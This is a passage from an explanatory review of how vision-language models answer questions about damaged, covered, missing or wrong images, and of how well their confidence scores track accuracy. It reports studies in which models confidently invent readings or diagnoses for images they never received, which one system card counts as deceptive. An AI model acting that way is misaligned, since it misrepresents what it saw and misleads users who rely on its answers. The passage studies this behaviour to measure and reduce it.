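Even for blur, the warnings covered only some of the errors. Under major motion blur, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 45 questions correctly and gave 25 warnings, so at least 30 of its wrong answers came with no warning. It had answered 24 wrongly on the clean charts. Several results for Claude and Gemini under major corruption are identical, including the number of warnings. This may be a copying error, so the figures don't support a close comparison of the two models.

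In a second experiment, Shin and colleagues covered parts of the charts. In the targeted version, software found text, such as axis labels and legends, and other areas that a vision model had weighted heavily, then covered at most 7% of the image in those places. The other versions covered a similar area without regard to content.

| Part covered | ChatGPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
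| Nothing | 70 | 76 | 88 |
| Essential content | 60 | 65 | 76 |
| One continuous block | 67 | 68 | 87 |
| Scattered grid cells | 63 | 73 | 83 |
| A corner | 67 | 69 | 86 |

Each score is the number of correct answers out of 100, so gaps of two or three mean little. Targeted covering lowered every model's score by 10 to 12 points, more than any untargeted version did. According to Shin and colleagues, the models often answered from what remained without mentioning that anything was hidden.

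Answering a question about a partly covered chart isn't always a mistake. If a sticker hides the number 40 on the axis of a sales chart, a reader can work it out from the 20 and the 60. If the sticker hides the whole axis, the chart still shows that one region sold more than another, but not how much either sold. Shin and colleagues didn't record which questions could still be answered from the covered charts. Gemini answered 76 correctly, which suggests that many could, so its 24 wrong answers probably include ordinary mistakes as well as questions it should have declined.

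### Newer models

More recent models cope well with some kinds of damage. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on scientific figures. Noise barely affected their scores: GPT-5.2 fell from 91.6 to 91.3, and Gemini stayed at 90.2. Low contrast lowered each score by about five points. Rotation did much more harm, lowering GPT-5.2 to 70.2 and Gemini to 72.0, even though it hides nothing in the picture and software can reverse it. The questions and the strength of the damage differ from those in CHART NOISe, so the scores don't measure progress since then.

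Models that perform about equally on clear documents can differ more on poor ones. *CC-OCR V2* (2026) found this with six leading models, most of which did worse on blurred and low-resolution pages. Whether the image was a photograph, a scan or a screenshot mattered less. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested models on identifying typefaces. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest on clean images, at 66.7%, but blur lowered its score by 17.3 points, to about the level of Qwen3-VL-8B, which stayed between 46% and 53% in every condition. Recognising a typeface probably takes finer detail than reading a word, so blur may do less harm to ordinary reading.

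A model that reads damaged images better won't necessarily mention the damage. *MMPCBench* (2026) tests whether models point out flaws in what a user gives them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended thinking, scored 8.0 on lightly degraded images, 11.0 on moderately degraded ones and 19.8 on severely degraded ones, compared with 70.7 when the image was missing. The low score for severe damage is more worrying than the one for light damage, which may be harmless because a model that can still read everything has little reason to mention it.

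Most of these tests use artificial damage, which may be milder than real damage. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) tried to reproduce a set of poor scans by converting clean PDFs to low-resolution grey images with a stamp across each page. A language model that answered questions from the OCR engine Tesseract's reading of these images scored 0.244, compared with 0.825 for the clean PDFs. The real scans were even harder to read. Common words, whose share falls as text becomes garbled, made up about 35% of the text in the clean PDFs, but 24% of Tesseract's output on the imitations and 15% of its output on the real scans.

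### Checking the image before the model reads it

Since models seldom report problems with an image, a developer might add a separate check that runs first. Shin and colleagues propose one for charts. They found that ARNIQA, a program that scores image quality, gave lower scores as corruption increased, but they didn't test whether any cut-off would separate usable charts from unusable ones. *FCMBench* (2026), a benchmark of documents for credit applications, recommends automatic checks for blur and bad cropping, and prompts that ask the user to retake the picture.

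A check like this should catch a page that is blurred or dark all over, but it will also reject some good pages, and a simple rule can reject many. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) includes an audit of 1,475 pages that began with a size rule, which flagged any page that would be less than 512 pixels wide if its longest side were shrunk to 1,024. Two people examined the 492 flagged pages at full resolution and found 83 whose recaptured image was unreadable. The audit used the rule only to choose pages for review, but a system that rejected every flagged page would have rejected about five readable pages for each unreadable one. Nobody reviewed the other 983 pages in this way, so the number of unreadable pages the rule missed is unknown.

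Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed a more refined score in *DocIQ*. They had 15 people rate each document image for overall quality, sharpness and colour, then trained a model to predict the ratings. The model outperformed general-purpose quality scorers, including on a second dataset that focused on OCR accuracy. Another option is to ask the vision-language model itself to rate the image. *Q-Doc* (2025) tests this by having models grade a document image with one of five words, from "excellent" to "bad".

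These scores all describe the whole page, but the user usually wants only one part of it. The smudged digit in the sales report takes up roughly 13 by 7 pixels, about one part in 18,000 of the scan, so it would hardly affect a page score. If coffee has ruined the lower half of the page, the assistant might reject the whole page because of its score, even though the user only asked about the chart above the stain. It would be better to find the cell or bar needed to answer the question and check that area. A blur check would still miss a sticker over the axis, because the sticker is sharp. Shin and colleagues suggest a separate detector for covered areas, which they also left untested.

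A developer can also check the output instead of the image. *OCR-Quality* (2025) compared ways of predicting how people had graded machine transcriptions. It scored each method out of 100 using F1, which combines the share of its predictions that are right with the share of cases it finds. GPT-4o as a judge scored 40.0 overall, and a method based on agreement among several models scored 48.0. Neither is accurate enough to decide on its own which pages a person should check.

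A developer learns more from two readings by the same model if the second starts from a different view. In *Seeing vs. Counting*, Liu (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribe 96 large grid drawings twice and settle each disagreement by looking at a crop of the disputed spot. With two upright readings, it got 57 drawings exactly right. When the second reading used a rotated copy, it got 86. The model tended to miss horizontal lines, and it missed the same ones again when the view didn't change. The drawings were clean, so on a damaged page this approach may help with marks that the model overlooks, but it can't recover marks that the damage has removed.

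### The Xerox scanner fault

A clean-looking scan can also be wrong. David Kriesel's *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* describes his discovery in July 2013 that Xerox office machines were changing digits. A scanned building plan came back with the wrong room sizes. ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw* cites a figure that changed from 21.11 to 14.13. In a table of costs, a 65 became an 85. Kriesel had turned text recognition off, so the machines had altered the image itself.

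The cause was a method of making files smaller. The software cut each page into small pieces, grouped those that looked alike, stored one piece from each group and reused it in place of the others. When it grouped a 6 with an 8, it could replace the 6 with a crisp copy of the 8. A safer version also stores the differences between the pieces, which corrects such mistakes, but the Xerox machines seem to have skipped that step.

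Xerox (2013) told customers that substitution was unlikely when they scanned normal office documents with the default settings, but possible with pages that had small type or stray pixels, were hard to read, or had been scanned several times. However, Kriesel had already reproduced the fault at the default compression setting and a higher resolution than the default. By his account, Xerox then confirmed an eight-year-old software bug that could affect every compression mode. The fault affected hundreds of thousands of machines, and the company released its first patches on 22 August.

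Kriesel noticed the errors only because the numbers made no sense. One room on the plan was labelled with a smaller area than a neighbour that was clearly smaller, and the 85 was out of order in a column that should have been sorted. Scanning again wouldn't always have helped, because one of the machines made the same substitutions every time.

A vision-language model could read such a scan perfectly and still give the user the wrong number. A sharp 8 would pass any image-quality check and give the model no visual reason to hedge. But in the sales report, the quarter's figures would no longer add up to the printed total, so checking the sums in an important table is worthwhile even when every digit is legible.

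## Answers about images that are missing or wrong

A model can also state a number when it has received no image. Suppose the upload of a sales report fails without an error message, and the user asks how many units the East region sold. If the assistant replies "about 42,000", the user can't tell from the reply whether the assistant guessed the number or read it in the image.

### Comparing answers with and without the image

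One way to check whether an answer came from an image is to ask the same question again with the image removed, blanked or swapped for another. If the answer stays the same, it didn't come from that image, even if it is correct.

| Change | What the model receives | Good reply to "How many units did East sell?" |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | The question alone | "I don't see an image. Could you attach it?" |
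| Blanked | An empty page of the same size | "The page is blank." |
| Swapped | The same chart with East at 70 | "About 70,000." |

A model that answers "about 42,000" in all three cases isn't using the height of the bar.

Comparing a model's answers with and without the image works well when the answer could be any of hundreds of values, but less well when the question's wording suggests the answer. Take the question "Does the axis start at zero?" Most bar charts start there, so a model would probably say yes without an image, but it would also say yes after reading the chart correctly. Matches like this are common with yes-or-no questions. If a model reads 100 charts correctly and then answers by coin toss without them, about 50 of its answers will match, and the removal test would wrongly count all 50 as independent of the image.

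A swap avoids this problem if the new image makes a different answer correct. If a model says yes to a chart whose axis starts at zero and no to an otherwise identical chart whose axis starts at 30, it must be using the axis. If it says yes to both, it has either ignored the axis or failed to read it. Swapping in another chart that starts at zero wouldn't show whether the model uses the axis, because the correct answer would still be yes.

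Repeated runs can give different answers even when the image is the same, so a changed answer is weaker evidence than it seems, and a developer should run each version several times. These tests also treat the image as a whole, whereas hiding only the East bar would test whether the answer depends on that bar.

### Descriptions of images that don't exist

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without attaching any. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, handwriting and licence plates. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models answered more than 60% of the questions without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing. The researchers call such an answer a mirage.

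Many of the answers were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number on a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342 and said there were exactly ninety-eight people in a crowd. When the researchers asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Some ordinary instructions made models more likely to answer confidently about missing images. When Asadi and colleagues told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most gave confident answers 90 to 100% of the time. A developer might well add that instruction to make an assistant more careful. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rates sharply. The companies' chat apps reported a missing image more often than their developer interfaces did, but this advantage disappeared once the prompt mentioned an attachment. The riskiest failure may therefore occur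 when the software loses the file but still tells the model that it is there.

The researchers simulated this failure with Gemini 3 Pro, asking it 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image. Normal results and replies without a diagnosis were both common, but diseases were more common overall. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

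### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues also measured how much of a model's score on standard tests survives without the images. They left the prompts unchanged and calculated

mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%

Four models kept an average of 70 to 80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

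The mirage score doesn't correct for chance. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that gets 70% right with the scans and guesses at random without them would have a mirage score of 71%, even though it has learned nothing from the wording.

Chance can't explain the whole effect, though. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, each question has five options, so random guessing would get about 20% right. GPT-5.1 got 61.5% right with the images and 43.8% without them. Subtracting 20 points from both figures lowers its mirage score from 71% to 57%, which is still high. Gemini 3 Pro depended on the images more, falling from 68.8% to 32.1% without them. The images added 36.7 points to its score, which doesn't fit the paper's statement that they always added less than the models could score without them.

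The researchers then trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat both the leading vision-language models and human radiologists, and its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. A correct answer with a convincing visual explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model used the image.

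None of the six benchmarks mainly tests reading values from charts. A model can guess the right option out of five far more easily than it can guess that a table lists 1,850, so the 70 to 80% figure probably doesn't apply to open questions about numbers.

### Why accuracy fell when the model had to guess

People who build benchmarks often look for guessable questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with simply leaving the image out. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did worse in 23, better in five and equally well in two.

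They attribute this to the model using different information under the two prompts. When told to guess, it reasons openly from the question and picks the most plausible option. When it answers as though the image were there, it also draws on patterns learned from similar questions, such as which kinds of options tend to be correct. They also found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which fits this explanation.

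But the comparison covers one model, and the guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, which may have affected the answers. The researchers call their explanation of the mechanism an inference. Whatever the cause, a developer who asks a model to guess may underestimate how many test questions it can answer without the image, so a test that removes the image should leave the prompt unchanged.

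The same test can clean up a benchmark. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models answered correctly without the image, which left 23 to 26% of the questions in each of three benchmarks. On what remained of MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from random guessing, because the filter kept questions whose wording leads models to a wrong option. Scores on a cleaned benchmark are therefore useful for comparing the models used to filter it, but they don't measure how well any of those models reads images.

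### Training a model to admit that a chart is missing

For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI deleted all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers, and tested its models on the questions. It classified 87% of the answers from its older model o3 as deceptive, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI counts a reply as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, such as by answering as though the model had read the chart.

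OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking for this situation by giving it tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. In some tasks, OpenAI removed an important part of the user's request, such as the image a question was about. In others, it disabled a tool or made the tool return errors. If a model gets no reward for admitting a problem, it may learn to invent answers, because the grader may mistake them for correct ones.

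The training probably accounts for much of the drop from 87% to 9%, but the test closely resembles what the model had practised. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that lack information or have no answer, gpt-5-thinking declined 53% of the questions it should have declined, only modestly more than o3's 44%. A model that has learned to notice a missing chart may still overlook a missing fourth-quarter column in an otherwise complete table.

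The improvement also didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) gave results for two newer reasoning models, separately for prompts with strict output rules and for more lenient prompts.

| Model | Strict output rules | Lenient output rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 54% |

These are the shares of questions the model tried to answer without the chart. OpenAI attributes part of GPT-5.2's result to instructions such as "Only output an integer", which don't allow it to say that the chart is missing. The model followed the format and made up a number. But GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 under lenient rules, so the format can't be the whole cause.

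A developer who needs a number for a spreadsheet can reduce the pressure on the assistant to invent one by also allowing a value such as "no image". Without that option, an honest assistant has to break the instructions when the image is missing.

### How GPT-5 could score so differently on two tests

A deception rate of 9% seems hard to reconcile with *Mirage*, where models including GPT-5 answered confidently more than 60% of the time on average. Several differences between the tests could explain the gap.

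The difference in questions probably matters most. Phantom-0 includes questions like "Identify the celestial object shown in this image", for which Mars or the Moon is an easy default answer. A question about one curve in a scientific chart has no such default, and it closely resembles the cases OpenAI used in training. The prompts differ too. Asadi and colleagues sent most of their questions with no other text, but they added "Answer based on the image" to some ambiguous ones, which implies that an image exists.

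The scoring method could overstate or understate the rate of mirages. Asadi and colleagues had GPT-5 check whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty, and they counted every other reply as a mirage. GPT-5 wasn't asked to check whether the reply described an image, so a confident general answer with no visual details would count as a mirage. An invented reading preceded by "probably" would not count, although OpenAI might well have classified it as deceptive.

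Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows a similar contrast. It did fairly well on missing images in MMPCBench but was also among the models in *Mirage*. Developers can't use a rate from one of these tests to predict how often an assistant will invent a reading in another setting. To measure that, they need to delete the images from questions that users actually ask and leave the rest of the system unchanged.

### Missing attachments in Anthropic's tests

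In May 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 on a wider range of missing material. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes 500 prompts that referred to something that wasn't there, such as an attachment, an earlier conversation or the contents of an unfilled template. The correct response was to ask for it. Opus 4.8 invented the missing material more often than Claude Mythos Preview did and slightly more often than Opus 4.7, though the margins of error overlap.

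The description doesn't mention images. Some of the missing attachments may have been images, but a model could do well on the set by noticing missing text files and conversations, so the result can't be compared directly with the one for CharXiv.

Anthropic's later publications give less detail on this point. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to "hallucinate inputs". This finding comes from a broad behavioural audit, and the card lists no separate test of missing context. Anthropic (2026) summarises five kinds of honesty test for Claude Sonnet 5.5, including one on made-up facts but none on missing attachments or images.

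### Looking for mirages inside the model

A model might also ignore an image that is present. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this in the internal states of open models. As a model processes text and images, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict something about the model from these numbers:

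p(mirage) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are values learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

To get labelled examples, the researchers asked each question with and without its image. They labelled the reply given with the image "mirage-like" if both replies gave the same answer in similar wording (a similarity score above 0.7, where 1 means the same mix of words). They labelled it "non-mirage-like" if the model reported a problem when the image was missing. They set aside cases in which the model answered confidently both times but the answer or wording changed.

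A probe could score well by learning which topics tend to produce mirages. To make this harder, Ben-Levi and colleagues reworded each question four times and looked for questions where one wording led to a mirage-like reply and another didn't. They trained the probes on these pairs and compared them with a classifier that used only the words of the replies. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

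| Benchmark | Ovis2.5-2B: probe | Ovis2.5-2B: words only | Qwen3-VL-32B: probe | Qwen3-VL-32B: words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 61.9% | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% | 57.2% | 45.5% |

The activations seem to contain some information that the words don't, most clearly on VQA-RAD. On other datasets, the probes' lead is sometimes only one to three points, and none of them is accurate enough to show whether a particular answer can be trusted.

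Another type of probe used the difference between the model's activations with and without the image, and reached 96 to 97% on VQA-RAD. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the label also comes from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image. The probe may be detecting that the two replies differ, which can be seen by reading them.

The label has the same weakness as the removal test. If a model reads "yes" from a scan but would have guessed "yes" without it, a genuine reading is labeled a mirage. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a model may say when an image is missing but ignore the image when it is there. Leaving out the changed answers also removes many cases where the image may have corrected a guess. When the researchers counted those cases as mirages instead, the probes became much less accurate.

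Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that the label combines two kinds of failure. In one, the model answers from the wording alone. In the other, the question leads it to form an internal representation of an image that isn't there, and it answers from that. To estimate how much the wording gives away, they calculated

PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

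A positive value means the question makes the correct answer more likely even without the image. For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro but −0.41 on VQA-RAD. The wording of the VQA-RAD questions therefore didn't help the model guess the correct answer on average, yet mirages still occurred. If the two kinds of mirage are real, rewriting guessable questions would fix only the first. The researchers present this distinction as a hypothesis and haven't tested it by changing the activations to see whether the answers change.

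### Catching a missing or wrong image in use

Ordinary software can catch many missing images before the model has to. It can check that a file arrived, that it opens and that it isn't one uniform colour. It should mention an attachment in the prompt only after confirming that the image is in the request.

A system can also run the removal test on live questions, though this requires a second request. Asadi and colleagues report that a system built around such comparisons eliminated mirages in a group of models for heart images without lowering diagnostic accuracy. For the sales report, getting "1,850" both with and without the page would be a strong warning, although a repeated "yes" would mean little.

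Neither check catches the wrong image. If the user attaches last year's report by mistake, the file still opens, and removing it still changes the answer. The model may read East's bar correctly and still give a figure for the wrong year. An assistant can make this mistake easier to spot by naming its source: "In the 2025 report you attached, East sold about 38,000 units." If the user asked about 2026 and the page is clearly from 2025, the assistant should point out the mismatch before giving the number.

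## Stated confidence and how often it is right

An assistant can misread a digit or a bar in a chart even when it receives the right image. One safeguard is to ask the model how sure it is. The number it writes in reply, such as "90%", is its stated confidence. A developer with access to the model's token probabilities can also compute an internal confidence, for example by averaging the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Either number is useful only if it is related to whether the answer is right, and it can be related in two ways.

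### Calibration and error detection

Confidence scores can be calibrated without being useful for detecting errors, and vice versa. They are calibrated if they match accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. They are useful for detecting errors if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the first property. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, giving fuller bins more weight:

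ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. An ECE of 0 is perfect. AUROC, the measure used earlier for repeated chart readings, covers the second property. In full, with ties counting half, it is

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ × P(c_right = c_wrong)

where c_right and c_wrong are the scores of a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one. The Brier score combines both properties. It is the average squared distance between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

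Brier = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (c − y)²

Suppose a model reads 100 table cells, gets 90 right and writes "90%" next to every one. All the answers fall into one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 90%, so the ECE is zero. But every right answer ties with every wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. The user knows that about ten cells are wrong, but not which ones. A second model also gets 90 right, but it writes "70%" next to each right value and "40%" next to each wrong one.

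| Measure | Always 90% | 70% if right, 40% if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.31 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

The second model is badly calibrated but far more useful, because the user only has to check the ten cells marked 40%. A developer who has seen these results can also easily correct for its scale by treating 70% as near certainty. The first model can't be corrected this way because its scores are all the same. The two models' Brier scores are almost equal, so a developer who looked only at those would miss the difference.

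Some models state the same confidence on nearly every answer. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) reports on two medical models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. One gave a confidence of 1 on 1,060 of 1,061 test examples, and the other did so on all 1,061.

### Two small models on damaged photographs

In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) compared the stated and internal confidence of two open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, on the same answers. The models saw 100 photographs of food, each with four possible names for the dish. Ferdous damaged the photographs in six ways, including compression, blur, glare and darkness, at three levels each. With the clean versions, this made 19 conditions and 3,800 predictions across the two models.

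Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Its internal confidence, the average probability of the answer's tokens, separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its stated confidence did.

| Condition | Wrong answers, out of about 100 | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
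| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Strong loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderate darkness | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe darkness | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The clean result is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on one wrong answer. With a single error, the AUROC is the share of right answers that scored higher than that error, and a different error might have ranked anywhere. The conditions with 7 to 13 errors are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion.

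Stated and internal confidence were both unreliable when images were very dark. When Ferdous cut the brightness to 15% and added noise, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing. Its stated confidence fell by only 0.029 and its internal confidence by 0.057. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.42, and its internal confidence was no better than chance at identifying its errors.

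SmolVLM's internal confidence was also a weaker guide in general, and several results were too uncertain to distinguish from chance. The model almost never stated its confidence, giving a number in only one of fifteen pilot attempts, so the comparison between stated and internal confidence comes from just one other model.

Ferdous then tried temperature scaling, a standard correction that stretches or compresses a model's confidence using one number, T, chosen on examples with known answers. For a single probability p, the corrected value p′ satisfies

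p′ ÷ (1 − p′) = (p ÷ (1 − p))^(1/T)

On clean photographs, Qwen2-VL-2B reported about 90% confidence and was right 99% of the time, so it was underconfident. The best-fitting temperature was T = 0.5, which squares the odds. A confidence of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, which become 81 to 1, or 98.8%. This reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on clean photographs from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe darkness, where 22% of the answers were right, the same correction raised a confidence of 87% to about 98%, and the ECE rose from 0.650 to 0.756. The ECE also rose in four other conditions, all with accuracy of 93% or lower.

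A different T wouldn't have solved this. Values above 1 pull the confidence towards 50% but never past it, so no temperature can turn 87% into 22%. Temperature also doesn't affect the order of the scores, so the AUROC stays the same. The correction doesn't account for whether a photograph is dark, and Ferdous recommends a separate check of image quality before the model answers.

The prompt may partly explain why the model's stated confidence barely varied. It included a sample reply with a confidence of 85, close to the 87 to 90 that the model gave. Ferdous used only this one prompt and notes that other prompts might produce more varied numbers. The multiple-choice format also gave the models no way to decline to answer, which would have been the best reply to many of the darkest photographs.

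### Confidence in larger models

The makers of proprietary models often don't release token probabilities, which leaves only the model's stated confidence. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all since replaced. They used images with 36 easy questions, 29 hard ones and 13 counting tasks. They damaged the images with noise, blur or JPEG compression at five levels and graded more than 3,700 answers by hand.

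On the easy questions, all three models were overconfident at every level of damage. Their accuracy fell as the damage increased, but their confidence stayed fairly stable. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened more clearly on the hard questions. GPT-4 Vision had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), and it also refused to answer hard questions more often than the others. Refusing is better for the user than a confident guess, but the ECE calculation excluded refusals, so declining the worst images could lower a model's ECE without making its confidence in the remaining answers more accurate.

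The counting tasks are more like reading an unlabelled bar. The researchers asked for a range that should contain the true number 95% of the time, but in most conditions fewer than 25% of the ranges contained it. Many of the single estimates were close, but the ranges around them were too narrow. A model that reads the East bar as 42 and gives "41.8 to 42.2" makes the same mistake. With only 13 counting questions, the exact percentages are imprecise, but the shortfall from 95% is far too large to be chance.

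Newer models can be right less often when they state higher confidence. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested whether models could tell real images from synthetic ones offered as legal evidence. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence 5 and 29% when it rated it 7. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 72% to 55% over the same range. This reversal may not occur when models read numbers from tables, which is a different skill from spotting fakes. But it shows that developers can't assume a higher rating means an answer is even slightly more likely to be right.

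Internal confidence can also be unreliable in larger models. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) gradually added noise to the part of an image that held the key evidence. Accuracy dropped sharply, but the average confidence, computed from token probabilities, barely moved. Ferdous found this pattern only in severe darkness. One possible reason for the difference is that Du and colleagues average over the whole response, including the reasoning, so a few uncertain tokens about the hidden detail have little effect on the average. *MedQ-Deg* (2026) reports that every model tested on medical images was also overconfident, and more so as image quality fell.

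### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

A single score can't show whether the model doubts its reading or its arithmetic. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained models to give two. The model describes what it sees, reasons to an answer, and then rates the description and the reasoning separately from 0 to 10. After dividing both ratings by 10, the system combines the visual score v and the reasoning score r using their harmonic mean:

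Φ = 2vr ÷ (v + r)

If v is 0.4 and r is 0.95, their harmonic mean, Φ, is 0.56, while their ordinary average is 0.68. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower score, which makes sense because correct arithmetic can't make up for misreading a bar in a chart.

The training uses reinforcement learning. The model answers each question several times, and the training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. Leaving out a separate format for penalizing individual words, the reward is

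reward = y − 2(Φ − y)² − 0.4(v − s)²

The first term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second is a penalty based on the Brier score. When Φ is 0.56, the penalty is 0.39 for a right answer and 0.63 for a wrong one. If Φ were 0.9, the penalty would be only 0.02 for a right answer but 1.62 for a wrong one. The average penalty is smallest when Φ equals the model's chance of being right. If the model couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it would do best by always giving its overall accuracy, like the model that writes "90%" next to every cell.

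The third term is meant to tie the visual score to what the model saw. Xiao and colleagues had no labels showing which descriptions were correct, so they estimated a visual certainty, s, from the model's behaviour. They hid 80% of the image and measured how much the token probabilities in the description changed (D). They also measured how widely the model spread its probability over possible tokens when it had the full image (H, the entropy). The estimate starts from

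S = log D − log H

S is high when the description depends strongly on the image and the model assigns one option for each token a clearly higher probability than the others. The researchers then rescale S to a value s between 0 and 1, relative to the other answers in the same training batch.

This estimate is a proxy for accuracy and can be wrong. A model that misreads an axis label may depend heavily on the image and assign high confidence to its reading of every bar, so s would be high even though every reading is wrong. When Xiao and colleagues compared the estimate with another model's judgments of 1,500 image descriptions, it separated correct from incorrect descriptions with an AUROC of 0.746. Because the rescaling is relative, a visual score of 0.8 doesn't mean the description has an 80% chance of being right.

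The results for Qwen3-VL-4B were good on average over 13 benchmarks, mostly mathematics problems with diagrams. RLCR, the strongest earlier method, uses a similar reward but only one confidence score.

| Measure | Original model | RLCR | VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.6% | 70.4% | 72.7% |
| ECE | 0.421 | 0.167 | 0.098 |
| AUROC | 0.524 | 0.694 | 0.763 |

For the 8B model, ECE fell from 0.401 to 0.071. Part of the improvement comes from higher accuracy, since an overconfident model that gets more answers right has a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy even if its confidence stays the same. The rise in AUROC is therefore stronger evidence that the confidence scores became more informative. The original model was barely better than chance at identifying its errors.

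Splitting the score barely changed the ECE by itself. It was 0.164 when Xiao and colleagues asked for two scores but kept the RLCR reward. It fell to 0.121 when they added the visual certainty term, and to 0.098 when they also put a heavier penalty on uncertain words in the descriptions of wrong answers. The choice of average also mattered, since the ECE was 0.145 with an ordinary average instead of the harmonic mean.

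### Whether the score depends on the reading

A well-calibrated score might still depend little on the work that produced the answer. A model could learn that it usually gets geometry problems wrong and give them all low scores without checking each diagram. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested for this by changing what the model had written before it gave its score.

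One test of VL-Calibration swapped the visual description for a different one and compared the probabilities of each possible confidence score before and after the swap. Confidence counted as nearly unchanged if the two sets of probabilities differed by no more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Qwen3-VL-4B, about 40% of swaps left confidence nearly unchanged before training, compared with 82–90% after, depending on the benchmark. In the 8B model, the share rose less, from 64–73% to 70–79%.

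These figures are less bad than they sound, because Yang and colleagues asked for replacement descriptions that were still consistent with the image and led to the same answer. A good confidence score should stay about the same when one accurate description replaces another. The swap test would be a problem for VL-Calibration only if the new descriptions were less accurate, which the instructions were meant to prevent. Swapping the final answer is a fairer test, because two different answers can't both follow from the same reasoning. Confidence stayed nearly the same in 58 to 72% of these swaps before the training and in 78 to 89% after it.

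The researchers also define two Trajectory-Grounding Scores, where the trajectory is the text leading to the answer. The "self" score is the model's confidence when it can use its own written reasoning minus its confidence when the software hides that reasoning. The "pair" score is its confidence after sound work minus its confidence after the same work with one planted error. The error may be in the description, the reasoning or the answer, and the score is the average across these three cases. Both scores run from −1 to 1, and a score near zero means that the text made little difference to the model's confidence.

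| Score | 4B, original | 4B, VL-Calibration | 8B, original | 8B, VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self | 0.043 | −0.012 | 0.079 | −0.018 |
| Pair | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.084 | 0.065 |

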